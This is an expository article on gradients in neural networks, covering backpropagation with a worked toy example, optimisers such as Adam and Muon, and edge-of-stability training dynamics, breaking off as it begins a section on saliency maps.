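# Gradients in neural networks: the direction of fastest change, its use in training, and its use in explaining outputs

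## What a gradient is and how a network's gradients are computed

The gradient of a function of several variables is the vector of its partial derivatives. At each point, its direction is the one in which the function rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train a network by repeatedly measuring its error on examples and moving the weights a little against the gradient of that error. Researchers who want to explain a trained network keep the weights fixed and take the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which shows which parts of an image or a text the output is most sensitive to. The simplest such explanation is a saliency map, an image showing the size of that gradient at each pixel.

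Both uses rest on the same calculus and very nearly the same computation. A network with two inputs and four weights is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = v · ReLU(a·x₁ + b·x₂) + c·x₂, with v = 3, a = 2, b = −1, c = −1

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At the input (1, 1), the expression in brackets equals 2 − 1 = 1, ReLU leaves it at 1, and the output is 3 − 1 = 2.

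### Partial derivatives and directional derivatives

The partial derivative of f with respect to x₁ is the rate at which f changes when x₁ alone moves:

∂f/∂x₁ = the limit, as h goes to 0, of [f(x₁ + h, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂)] / h

In the example, raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 increases the output from 2 to 2.6, a rate of 6. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output from 2 to 1.6, a rate of −4. The gradient is the vector of these two rates, ∇f(1, 1) = (6, −4), and its length is √(36 + 16), about 7.2.

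Most changes of interest move several coordinates at once. The directional derivative of f along a direction u, a vector of length 1, is the limit of [f(x + t·u) − f(x)] / t as t goes to 0. For a differentiable function, it equals the dot product ∇f · u, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. In the example, the rate along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 is (6 − 4)/√2, about 1.4, because the second input's effect partly cancels the first's. The rate is zero along (4, 6)/√52, which is at right angles to the gradient.

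*Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of "differentiable": near the point, some linear function must approximate f so well that the error, divided by the distance from the point, goes to zero. The gradient is the vector that defines this linear function. Partial derivatives can exist even when no such linear function does. For example, x²y/(x² + y²), with the value 0 at the origin, has two partial derivatives of zero there, but it rises at a rate of about 0.35 along the diagonal.

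### Why the gradient is the steepest direction

Write g for the gradient at some point and suppose it is not zero. The steepest direction is the unit vector u that makes g · u largest. To find it, subtract from g the part that lies along u. What remains is a vector, and its squared length cannot be negative:

0 ≤ ‖g − (g·u)u‖² = ‖g‖² − (g·u)²

Hence |g · u| ≤ ‖g‖, which is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for a unit vector. Equality requires the remainder to be zero, so u must lie on the same line as g. Of the two unit vectors on that line, only u = g/‖g‖ makes the product positive. The function therefore rises fastest in the direction of the gradient, at rate ‖g‖, and falls fastest in the opposite direction, at the same rate.

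In the example, the output rises fastest in the direction (6, −4)/7.2, or about (0.83, −0.55). A step of length 0.1 in that direction raises the output from 2 to 2.72, while a step of the same length along x₁ raises it only to 2.60.

The proof uses the ordinary Euclidean length of each step. Under another norm, meaning another way to measure length, the direction of fastest change can be different. The proof also compares only rates of change at a single point, so it doesn't show which of two long paths would change the function more.

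### The approximation and its reach

The same linear function gives the first-order Taylor approximation. For a small displacement d,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · d

This approximation is accurate only near x. For example, t² has slope 2 at t = 1. For a step of 0.1, the approximation gives 1.2 and the true value is 1.21. For a step of 1, it gives 3 and the true value is 4, so a step ten times larger makes the error a hundred times larger.

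The approximation fails in another way for the toy network. The network's function consists of flat pieces, so the approximation is exact as long as 2x₁ − x₂ stays positive. The nearest input where it stops being positive is about 0.45 away from (1, 1). Past that boundary ReLU outputs zero, f is −x₂, and the gradient is (0, −1). If the first input is set to zero, moving from (1, 1) to (0, 1), the approximation predicts 2 − 6 = −4, but the actual output is −1. Nobody could detect this error from the gradient (6, −4) alone, even if it were computed exactly. A gradient therefore may not answer "what if this feature were absent?", because removing a feature is a large step.

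### A network as a composed function

Real networks repeat the toy example's pattern at a larger scale. Bareilles and colleagues write a network as a recursion that starts with the input, a₀ = x. Each layer i multiplies the previous vector by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed nonlinear function ρ to each coordinate, so that aᵢ = ρ(Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁). The vectors aᵢ are the network's activations. The function ρ can be ReLU, for example, or a smooth function such as the hyperbolic tangent or GELU, a rounded relative of ReLU. Without a nonlinear function, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single matrix, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

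The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, its logit. A language model produces one logit for each token, a word or piece of a word, in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits s₁, …, s_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

A loss function then measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over the examples.

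Suppose the toy network's output, 2, is the logit of the correct class, and the only other class has a logit fixed at 0. Softmax gives the correct class a probability p of e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and the loss is −ln p, about 0.13. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit is p − 1, about −0.12. Raising the logit a little therefore lowers the loss, but only slightly, because p is already close to 1.

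### Backpropagation

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. Under this rule, if y depends on x through an intermediate quantity u, then dy/dx = dy/du · du/dx. If x affects y by several routes, dy/dx is the sum of the products for each route.

The procedure has two passes. The forward pass evaluates the network and keeps the intermediate values, which in the example are z = a·x₁ + b·x₂ = 1 and h = ReLU(z) = 1. The backward pass starts at the output, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and computes the derivative of the output with respect to each earlier quantity in turn.

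| Quantity | Calculation | Derivative of f |
|---|---|---|
| f | starting value | 1 |
| v | 1 × h | 1 |
| h | 1 × v | 3 |
| c | 1 × x₂ | 1 |
| x₂, direct route | 1 × c | −1 |
| z | 3 × 1 (the slope of ReLU at z = 1) | 3 |
| a | 3 × x₁ | 3 |
| b | 3 × x₂ | 3 |
| x₁ | 3 × a | 6 |
| x₂, route through z | 3 × b | −3 |

The input x₂ affects the output by two routes, which contribute −1 and −3 to its derivative, for a total of −4. One backward pass has produced all six derivatives: (1, 3, 3, 1) for the weights (v, a, b, c) and (6, −4) for the inputs.

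The pass computes the 3 at z once and uses it four times. This saves little work in a network this small, but much more in a deep one. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, notes that each derivative is a sum over all paths from one quantity to the other, where each path contributes the product of its slopes, and that the work of writing out this sum typically grows exponentially with depth. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, paths between one input and the output. The backward pass goes over each of the 90,000 connections between those hidden layers only once.

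### What a gradient costs

The naive way to compute a gradient, used above to get the rates 6 and −4, is to nudge each number separately and measure how the output changes. With n numbers this takes n + 1 evaluations of the function, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion and one forward passes for a single gradient. The result is also inexact because, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, points out, a small nudge increases rounding error and a large one increases approximation error.

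Backpropagation avoids both problems. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues proved in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) that for any program built from additions, multiplications, reciprocals, exponentials, logarithms and ReLUs, the forward and backward passes together take at most five times as many operations as the program alone, however many inputs it has. The five comes from multiplication. Computing w = u·v takes one operation in the forward pass. The backward pass takes four more, because it multiplies the derivative already found for w by v and adds the result to the running total for u, then multiplies the same derivative by u and adds that result to the running total for v. No operation on the list requires more than this, so the bound holds for the whole program.

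Measured times tend to be below the bound. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, timed several methods on a formula for the free energy of a fluid mixture. With 50 variables, nudging took about 29 times as long as evaluating the formula, and a method that carries derivatives forward from one input at a time took nearly 8 times as long. The backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the formula, both with 8 variables and with 50.

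This efficiency applies only to the gradient of a single number. Griewank stresses that there is no equally efficient way to get the derivatives of many outputs at once, because the computation grows with the number of outputs. Training is unaffected because the loss is a single number, but a researcher who wants a separate input gradient for each of a classifier's 1,000 logits has to run 1,000 backward passes. The backward pass also requires memory, because it uses the forward pass's intermediate values in reverse order, and the simplest implementation stores them all. Programmers can greatly reduce the storage by keeping only some of the values and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, a technique known as checkpointing.

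### History

Gradient descent is much older than backpropagation. Augustin-Louis Cauchy presented it to the French Académie des Sciences on 18 October 1847, as Lemaréchal (2012) recounts in *Cauchy and the Gradient Method*. Cauchy wanted to compute the orbit of a heavenly body from equations in six unknowns, and proposed to step against the derivatives of a function that is zero at the solution. He gave no proper proof that the steps converge and promised a further paper, which does not seem to exist. Backpropagation has no single inventor. According to Griewank, Ostrowski used it in the mid-1960s for models of chemical processes, Seppo Linnainmaa discovered it in 1970 as a way to estimate rounding errors, Bernt Speelpenning arrived at it through compilers in 1980, and Griewank himself rediscovered it in 1987. Baydin and colleagues add that Paul Werbos had described it formally in 1974, but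 it became famous among neural network researchers only through the work of David Rumelhart and colleagues in 1986.

### The kink of a ReLU

ReLU has no derivative at zero, because its slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The toy network reaches this point at the input (1, 2), where z = 2 − 2 = 0. The backward pass still needs a number for the slope. It returns (0, −1) if the slope is set to 0 and (6, −4) if it is set to 1. Neither result is the gradient of f, because f has no gradient at this input.

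Any value from 0 to 1 is a valid subgradient at zero, meaning that a line with that slope touches the graph there and never rises above it. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the main software libraries, all use 0. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) says that, pragmatically, this is not a concern because training starts from random weights and the chance of landing exactly on zero is practically nil.

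That is roughly right, but the reason is less obvious than it seems. Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels, in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019), sampled random ReLU networks and found that exact zeros occur inside them with non-zero probability. (In a network without constant terms, a layer whose units are all off passes exact zeros to the next.) So one cannot assume that the ordinary chain rule applies. They still proved that backpropagation returns the true gradient for all but a negligible set of weights.

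Within that negligible set, automatic differentiation can give the wrong derivative, even for a function with no kink. Bareilles and colleagues give the example ReLU(−x) + x − ReLU(x), which is zero for every x. With the usual convention, automatic differentiation assigns it a derivative of 1 at x = 0. The software differentiates the formula as written, so two formulas for the same function can give different derivatives.

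Computers also round, which makes exact zeros more common than the theory allows. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, trained two copies of a network on images of handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. One copy used slope 0 at the kink and the other used slope 1. Their weights matched exactly until iteration 65, when a value in the first hidden layer came out as exactly zero, and then drifted apart. This did not happen in 64-bit arithmetic. For a network with three hidden layers, the choice of slope changed the gradient on some part of the data for 40 per cent of randomly drawn weight settings in 32-bit arithmetic, for all of them in 16-bit, and for none in 64-bit. Slope 0 was the most stable choice in training, which gives a practical reason for the libraries' convention. For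 someone reading an input gradient, the jump from (6, −4) on one side of the kink to (0, −1) on the other is a more serious problem than the exact kink.

### The weight gradient and the input gradient

The backward pass in the table gave derivatives for both weights and inputs, which are easy to confuse. The derivatives for weights measure the effect of changing the weights, while those for inputs measure the effect of changing the inputs.

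The weight gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. In the example, it is the loss's derivative with respect to the logit, −0.12, times (1, 3, 3, 1), or about (−0.12, −0.36, −0.36, −0.12). Training changes the model by subtracting a small multiple of this vector, which raises all four weights and the correct class's logit. The input gradient, (6, −4), holds the weights fixed and describes how the output changes near this one input. Increasing x₁ slightly raises the output, while increasing x₂ slightly lowers it.

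The derivative with respect to a weight can be zero when the derivative with respect to its input is not, and vice versa. If the input is (1, 0), the derivatives with respect to b and c are zero, because both weights multiply an input of zero, and training on this example would not change them. The input gradient is still (6, −4), so the output remains as sensitive to x₂ as before. If the input is (1, 1) but b and c are zero, the output does not depend on x₂, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero. The derivatives of the output with respect to b and c are 3 and 1, however, and a training step would make the output depend on x₂.

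Computing a weight gradient requires the right answer, because the loss depends on it, and in practice engineers average the gradient over many examples. An input gradient is computed for a single input and doesn't require the right answer, but someone has to choose which output to differentiate. The toy network's logit has an input gradient of (6, −4), while the probability that softmax computes from that logit has an input gradient of only about (0.63, −0.42) at the same input and weights.

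## How training uses the gradient, and what "steepest" depends on

Gradient descent repeats a single rule. If w is the vector of all the weights and L is the loss, each step replaces w with

w − η∇L(w)

where the learning rate η is a small positive number chosen by the engineer. The length of a step is η times the length of the weight gradient, so steps get shorter where the loss is flatter.

The two-input network outputs 2 at the input (1, 1). Suppose the target is 1 and the loss is ½(f − 1)², which starts at 0.5. The loss's derivative with respect to the output is f − 1 = 1, so its gradient with respect to the weights equals the output's gradient from the earlier table, (1, 3, 3, 1). With η = 0.01, one step moves the weights (v, a, b, c) from (3, 2, −1, −1) to (2.99, 1.97, −1.03, −1.01). The output becomes 2.99 × 0.94 − 1.01, about 1.80, and the loss falls to about 0.32.

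The first-order approximation predicts a fall of η‖∇L‖² = 0.01 × 20 = 0.20, to a loss of 0.30. It is slightly too optimistic here and becomes useless for larger steps:

| Learning rate | Predicted loss after one step | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | −0.50 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | −1.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | −3.50 | 2.42 |

A squared error can't be negative, so the last three predictions are impossible. A rate of 0.05 happens to give almost exactly the right answer, while 0.2 overshoots so far that the ReLU outputs zero. The derivatives for v, a and b are then zero, and further training on this example can change only c.

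### Minibatches and momentum

Computing the exact weight gradient would require a backward pass for every example in the dataset at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead averages the gradient over a small random sample, called a minibatch. This average is correct in expectation but noisy. Its expected squared error is the variance of the single-example gradients, summed over all weights, divided by the batch size (Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*). The gradient noise scale is the batch size at which this error equals the squared length of the true gradient.

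Larger batches reduce the noise with diminishing returns. In a simplified model with the same curvature in every direction, a batch as large as the noise scale makes half as much progress per step as the exact gradient would, if each uses its best learning rate. Doubling the batch raises this to only two thirds and doubles the computation per step.

Most optimisers also use momentum, which adds to each step a fraction ρ of the previous one. Nagwekar (2025), in *Towards Guided Descent*, traces the idea to Boris Polyak's "heavy ball" method of 1964:

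next w = w − η∇L(w) + ρ(w − previous w)

With a momentum coefficient of ρ = 0.9, a gradient that stays the same from step to step builds up steps ten times as long as those of plain gradient descent, while one that reverses at every step produces steps about half as long. Momentum therefore speeds up movement in directions where successive gradients point the same way and slows it where they reverse.

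### Steepest does not mean towards the minimum

The loss L = w₁² + 10w₂² has its minimum at (0, 0). At the point (1, 1), its gradient is (2, 20), so gradient descent moves in the direction (−2, −20). The minimum lies in the direction (−1, −1), 39 degrees away. Reducing w₂ there lowers the loss ten times as fast as reducing w₁, so the steepest step reduces w₂ ten times as much as w₁.

Each step multiplies w₁ by 1 − 2η and w₂ by 1 − 20η. If η is 0.09, w₂ changes sign at every step, but its magnitude shrinks by a fifth. If η is 0.11, w₂ still changes sign, but its magnitude grows by a fifth each time, so the descent diverges even though w₁ is moving towards zero. Both weights share one rate, so it must be below 0.1, although w₁ alone would converge at any rate below 1. Even the best fixed rate, 1/11, takes 35 steps to bring the point a thousand times closer to the minimum.

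The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this difference in curvature. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes as one weight changes. For this loss, the Hessian has 2 and 20 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue, here 20, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and researchers call it the sharpness. On any quadratic bowl, gradient descent diverges when the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

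The Hessian also accounts for the error in the first prediction for the two-input network. Writing g for the gradient and H for the Hessian, the second-order approximation is

L(w − ηg) ≈ L(w) − η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

In that network gᵀHg is 412, so the last term is about 0.02, which is the gap between the predicted 0.30 and the actual 0.32. The network's sharpness at the starting weights is about 20.7, so the limit for the learning rate is about 0.097.

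Newton's method uses this information directly, multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. In the bowl, this turns (2, 20) into (1, 1), and one step reaches the minimum. But a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so engineers cannot compute or invert it.

Changing units would have the same effect in this example. If u = √10 w₂, the loss becomes w₁² + u², a round bowl, and its negative gradient points straight at the minimum from everywhere. The steepest direction therefore depends on the units of the weights, just as the direction of an input gradient depends on the units of the inputs.

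### The steepest step under other norms

Changing units is one way to change how a step's length is measured. More generally, any norm defines its own steepest step, which is the step d of length at most 1 in that norm that makes g · d as negative as possible. For the Euclidean norm, this is −g/‖g‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument given earlier.

The maximum norm measures a step by its largest component, so a step of length 1 can move every weight by up to 1. Since g · d is the sum of the products gᵢdᵢ, one can minimise each product separately by setting dᵢ to −1 where gᵢ is positive and to +1 where it is negative, so the steepest step is −sign(g). In the elongated bowl at (1, 1), this step is (−1, −1), which points at the minimum partly because of the starting point. From (1, 0.1), the sign step is still (−1, −1), but the minimum lies in the direction (−1, −0.1). Sign steps of fixed length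 also never converge, because they do not shrink near the minimum.

A third norm treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. The spectral norm of a matrix D is the largest factor by which D can stretch a vector. Deriving its steepest step requires the singular value decomposition, which writes the gradient matrix G as UΣVᵀ, or equivalently as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The vectors uᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so do the vectors vᵢ. The singular values σᵢ are the sizes of the terms. The first-order change in the loss is the sum of the products of matching entries of G and D, which equals

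σ₁ u₁ᵀDv₁ + σ₂ u₂ᵀDv₂ + …

If D has spectral norm at most 1, it cannot lengthen any vᵢ, so each uᵢᵀDvᵢ is at least −1. The sum is therefore at least −(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and D = −UVᵀ reaches this bound because it makes every uᵢᵀDvᵢ equal to −1. The steepest step is therefore the negative of the gradient matrix with every non-zero singular value replaced by 1.

Take the gradient matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), whose singular values are 9 and 1. Its sign matrix consists entirely of ones, and UVᵀ is the identity matrix. The table shows how much a step against each matrix would lower the loss, to first order, if one scaled the step to length 1 under each norm:

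| Step against | Euclidean length 1 | Maximum norm 1 | Spectral norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gradient | **9.06** | 16.4 | 9.11 |
| its signs | 9.00 | **18** | 9.00 |
| UVᵀ | 7.07 | 10 | **10** |

Each step is the steepest by its own measure but not by the other two. The gradient step moves nine times as far along the first singular direction as along the second, the sign step moves only along the first, and the spectral step moves equally far along both.

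None of this shows which norm is best for training, but *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) gives one reason to prefer the spectral norm. For a single linear layer with a squared loss and inputs of a fixed length, the loss after a step D is at most the first-order prediction plus a constant times the square of D's spectral norm. Minimising this bound gives a step in the direction −UVᵀ. The spectral norm is natural here because it limits how much a change in the weights can change the layer's output. Extending the argument to whole networks requires more complicated mathematics.

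### Adam, Shampoo and Muon

These norms correspond to widely used optimisers. Adam, the standard optimiser for much of the past decade, keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It then moves the weight by −η·m/√v. Without averaging, m is g and √v is |g|, so the step is −η·sign(g), which Bernstein and Newhouse show is steepest descent under the maximum norm. They also note that sign descent gives every matrix a step of the same size, however small its gradient, and suggest that this may be a major reason why Adam does better than plain gradient descent on language models.

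Averaging, however, makes Adam's steps differ from those of sign descent. If a derivative alternates between +1 and −1, sign descent takes full steps back and forth, while Adam, with the usual setting of 0.9 for the average m, takes steps about 5 per cent as large. Crawshaw, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent*, prove that the full Adam step is also a steepest step, but under a norm that depends on m and v and so changes at every step. This result is weaker than it may seem, because one can construct such a norm for almost any step that lowers the loss to first order.

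Minibatch noise also affects sign steps differently from SGD steps, which are correct on average. Suppose a weight's derivative is −1 on nine examples out of ten and +19 on the tenth. The average is +1, so the weight should decrease, but a sign step based on one random example increases it nine times out of ten. Naganuma and colleagues derived noise scales that match the sign and spectral norms and used them to enlarge the batch during training. On a language model with 160 million weights, they matched the validation loss of runs with a fixed batch size in up to 66 per cent fewer steps. The saving in computation is smaller, because the later steps use larger batches.

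Bernstein and Newhouse connected steepest descent under the spectral norm to Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018. Shampoo multiplies the gradient matrix on both sides by inverse fourth roots of accumulated matrices, and without the accumulation its step is exactly −η·UVᵀ. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced later in 2024, takes nearly the same step with less computation. It averages the gradients with momentum, then uses Newton–Schulz iteration, a series of matrix multiplications, to push the singular values of the result towards 1.

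Each round of the simplest version of the procedure replaces a matrix X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. This keeps the singular directions and changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Dividing the example matrix by 10 first gives singular values of 0.9 and 0.1. After one round they are 0.99 and 0.15, and after seven both are above 0.96. Practical versions use polynomials that converge faster.

Engineers use Muon only for the matrices inside the network. They train the other weights with Adam or AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Crawshaw and colleagues show that this combination is still steepest descent, under a norm that takes the larger of the two parts' lengths. In their experiments with language models of up to 774 million weights, standard Muon needed a carefully tuned learning rate, but their variant, which sets the length of its steps differently,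 worked well over a much wider range of rates.

### Large models trained with Muon

Developers trained several of the largest models of 2025 and 2026 with Muon. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's engineers used it for most of the model because it converged faster and made training more stable. They kept AdamW for the embeddings, the prediction head, the normalisation weights and a few other small components. A PyTorch post on Muon lists DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion weights, alongside Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, with a trillion, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, the latter with 744 billion. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant called MuonClip.

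For GLM-5, Zhipu split some attention matrices into one block per attention head and applied Muon to each block separately, which closed a performance gap. A step that is steepest for the whole matrix is generally not steepest for its blocks, so engineers have to choose both a norm and the matrices it applies to.

Direct comparisons mostly favour Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares it with AdamW on two models, one with 30 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other with 72 billion weights trained on 1 trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. The advantage is less clear in fine-tuning. When PyTorch's contributors fine-tuned a 16-billion-weight model, Muon did better on three of four tests, by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, and worse on the fourth by 1.5. Muon also stores one running average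 per weight instead of Adam's two, which cut peak memory by 9 per cent in their test on a smaller model.

It is less certain that Muon works well because it takes the steepest step under the spectral norm. PyTorch's explanation is that a few large singular directions dominate the gradients of language models, and that Muon amplifies the rare but useful ones. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) lists several other explanations, including that Muon makes about as much first-order progress as Adam but loses less of it to curvature. According to *Muon is Not That Special* (2026), updates with random or even inverted singular values work just as well. If that is right, Muon's success cannot be due to setting all the singular values to 1.

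Huang's experiment also suggests that the steepest local step can be the wrong goal. In a network of two linear layers, Muon moved the first layer toward a fixed target more slowly than SGD. But when both layers trained together, the network reached the required accuracy in 11,535 steps with Muon on the first layer, compared with 13,054 with SGD. The evidence is weak because Huang gave both optimisers the same learning rate. SGD's steps shrink with the gradient but Muon's do not, so the same rate produces different step lengths.

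### The edge of stability

Whatever the norm, a step that is too long for the curvature can raise the loss. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) states the classical guarantee for gradient descent with learning rate η. If the sharpness never exceeds some number ℓ, each step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηℓ/2)‖∇L‖². This is positive whenever ℓ is below 2/η, so the loss should fall at every step if the learning rate is small enough for the curvature.

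Neural networks can keep training after the sharpness reaches 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with gradients computed on the full dataset and measured the sharpness during training. It rose to 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. In one run, they trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, with a learning rate of 0.01, so 2/η was 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, as they would in a quadratic bowl. The swings grew for about 215 steps, until the loss jumped. On a quadratic, gradient descent would then have diverged, but here the loss began to fall again, with frequent small rises.

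The learning rate sets the level at which the sharpness stops rising. In another run, Cohen and colleagues trained at a rate of 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at about 300. Momentum changes the limit. For Polyak's method with ρ = 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η, and the sharpness rose to that value.

A small enough learning rate would avoid the problem but make training very slow. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image network with infinitesimally small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009. In a smaller network, training at a stable rate took 3,700 steps to make the same progress as 1,000 steps at a larger, unstable rate.

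The result does not fully hold in ordinary training. With minibatches, the learning rate and batch size strongly affect the sharpness, but it does not settle at a fixed value. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls near the end of training. It also rises less in shallow or very wide networks and on easy tasks. Nobody has yet explained why it rises.

### Why training does not diverge

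Damian and colleagues explained why the descent survives. Their mechanism is visible in a loss with only two weights, simplified from an example in Berthier (2026), *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − εy, where ε is a small positive number

This is a valley along the line x = 0. Its floor slopes gently down towards larger y. The curvature across the valley is y, so the valley narrows as the descent proceeds. One step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηy and adds η(ε − ½x²) to y.

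With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, y rises by 0.003 per step while x is close to zero. Once y passes 2/η, about 6.67, the factor 1 − ηy is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and |x| grows. When |x| exceeds √(2ε), about 0.14, the term ½x² exceeds ε and y starts to fall. After y drops below 6.67, the swings in x shrink and the cycle starts over.

The general argument follows the same steps. Let u be the most sharply curved direction, S the sharpness, and x the distance of the weights from the centre of the valley along u. The gradient there is approximately

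∇L(centre) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The second term causes the swings. The third, which a quadratic approximation leaves out, is a multiple of the gradient of the sharpness, so each step also moves the weights a little towards lower sharpness. This push depends on x², so it points the same way on both sides of the valley, while the swings cancel. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their analysis covers only the case where a single direction has reached that limit.

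### What central flows predict

Often several directions reach the limit at once, and the swings can then become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore stopped trying to predict each step and predicted the average path instead. Averaging over the swings removes the term in x but leaves the term in x². When one direction is at the limit, this gives a smooth curve, the central flow, that obeys

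dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average of x². Since the sharpness stays near 2/η, only one value of σ² is possible, the one at which the push towards lower sharpness exactly offsets the tendency of the sharpness to rise. The curve then follows the negative gradient with the part that would increase the sharpness removed. When more directions are at the limit, a matrix takes the place of σ², and an optimisation problem determines its entries.

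The central flow numerically predicts the path of the weights, the size of the swings and the average loss. The average loss is the loss on the valley floor plus a contribution from the swings, which is σ²/η for a single direction. Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow on several kinds of network. In a vision transformer, one direction reached the limit around step 2,900 and a second around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout and correctly predicted the size of the swings, while the path of ordinary gradient descent with infinitesimal steps drifted far from the actual weights.

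These results explain how training can progress while the loss keeps jumping. The loss never rises along the central flow, so the jumps come from the swings across the valley. Most of the gradient at any one step also points across the valley, and this part cancels out over the following steps. At the edge of stability, the weight gradient at a single step is therefore a poor guide to the overall direction of training, even though it gives the direction of steepest descent exactly.

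A higher learning rate moves the weights along the path faster, but it also confines them to regions of lower sharpness, which changes the solution that training finds. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived a similar flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. It shows that RMSProp moves the weights towards less curved regions, where it can take longer steps.

The predictions become less accurate at very large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. This happens more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. The theory covers only training that uses the full dataset at every step. Extending it to minibatches is an open problem, so the theory does not yet describe how companies train large language models.

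### Derivations from 2026

The original derivation of the central flow was informal. It treated the swings as fast compared with everything else and relied on experiments to show that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Two papers from 2026 replace different parts of that argument.

Berthier identifies conditions under which the central flow is the limit of gradient descent. The loss must be a steep valley plus a small slope along its floor, with a number ε setting the size of the slope. As ε goes to zero, the motion separates into three timescales. The swings happen from one step to the next, while the cycles of rising and falling sharpness and the movement along the valley take on the order of 1/√ε and 1/ε steps, respectively. For ε = 0.0001, the three timescales are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The central flow describes the slowest motion, and the cycles appear as a smaller correction. Berthier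 also derives equations for these cycles when several directions are at the stability limit, a case that Damian and colleagues had left open.

The derivation, which Berthier describes as formal and not rigorous, still assumes that the sharpness stays at or below 2/η. This assumption fails in the two-weight example if x is exactly zero, because then there is no swing to grow and y keeps rising past the limit indefinitely. Berthier's full version of the example adds a small slope in x to prevent this.

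Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, removes that assumption. The model consists of three linked equations, for the centre of the swings, their direction u and their size x. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing. The direction turns towards the most sharply curved one, and the size changes according to

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

so it grows when the sharpness S is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. Nothing in the equations forces the sharpness to stay near 2/η. It does so because a larger x pushes the centre towards lower sharpness, as in the two-weight example.

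Edge Flow also reproduces the spikes in the loss when training first reaches the limit, which the central flow averages away. The spikes occur because x starts out tiny and takes many steps to grow large enough to push the sharpness back down, and by then the sharpness has overshot the limit. Marion found that a simulated version of the descent corrects itself sooner if its initial swing is larger. At its coarsest setting, the simulation takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent, while each step of the central flow requires finding the Hessian's leading eigenvectors and solving an optimisation problem. Marion's derivation is also informal and, like Berthier's, applies to gradient descent on the full dataset.

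## Saliency maps: the gradient with respect to the input as an explanation

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the input gradient of a single output has about 150,000 entries. A saliency map shows the largest entries as bright areas, which people usually interpret as the parts of the photograph that matter to the output. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". This interpretation needs an argument, because the gradient itself measures only how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

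### Explanation vectors

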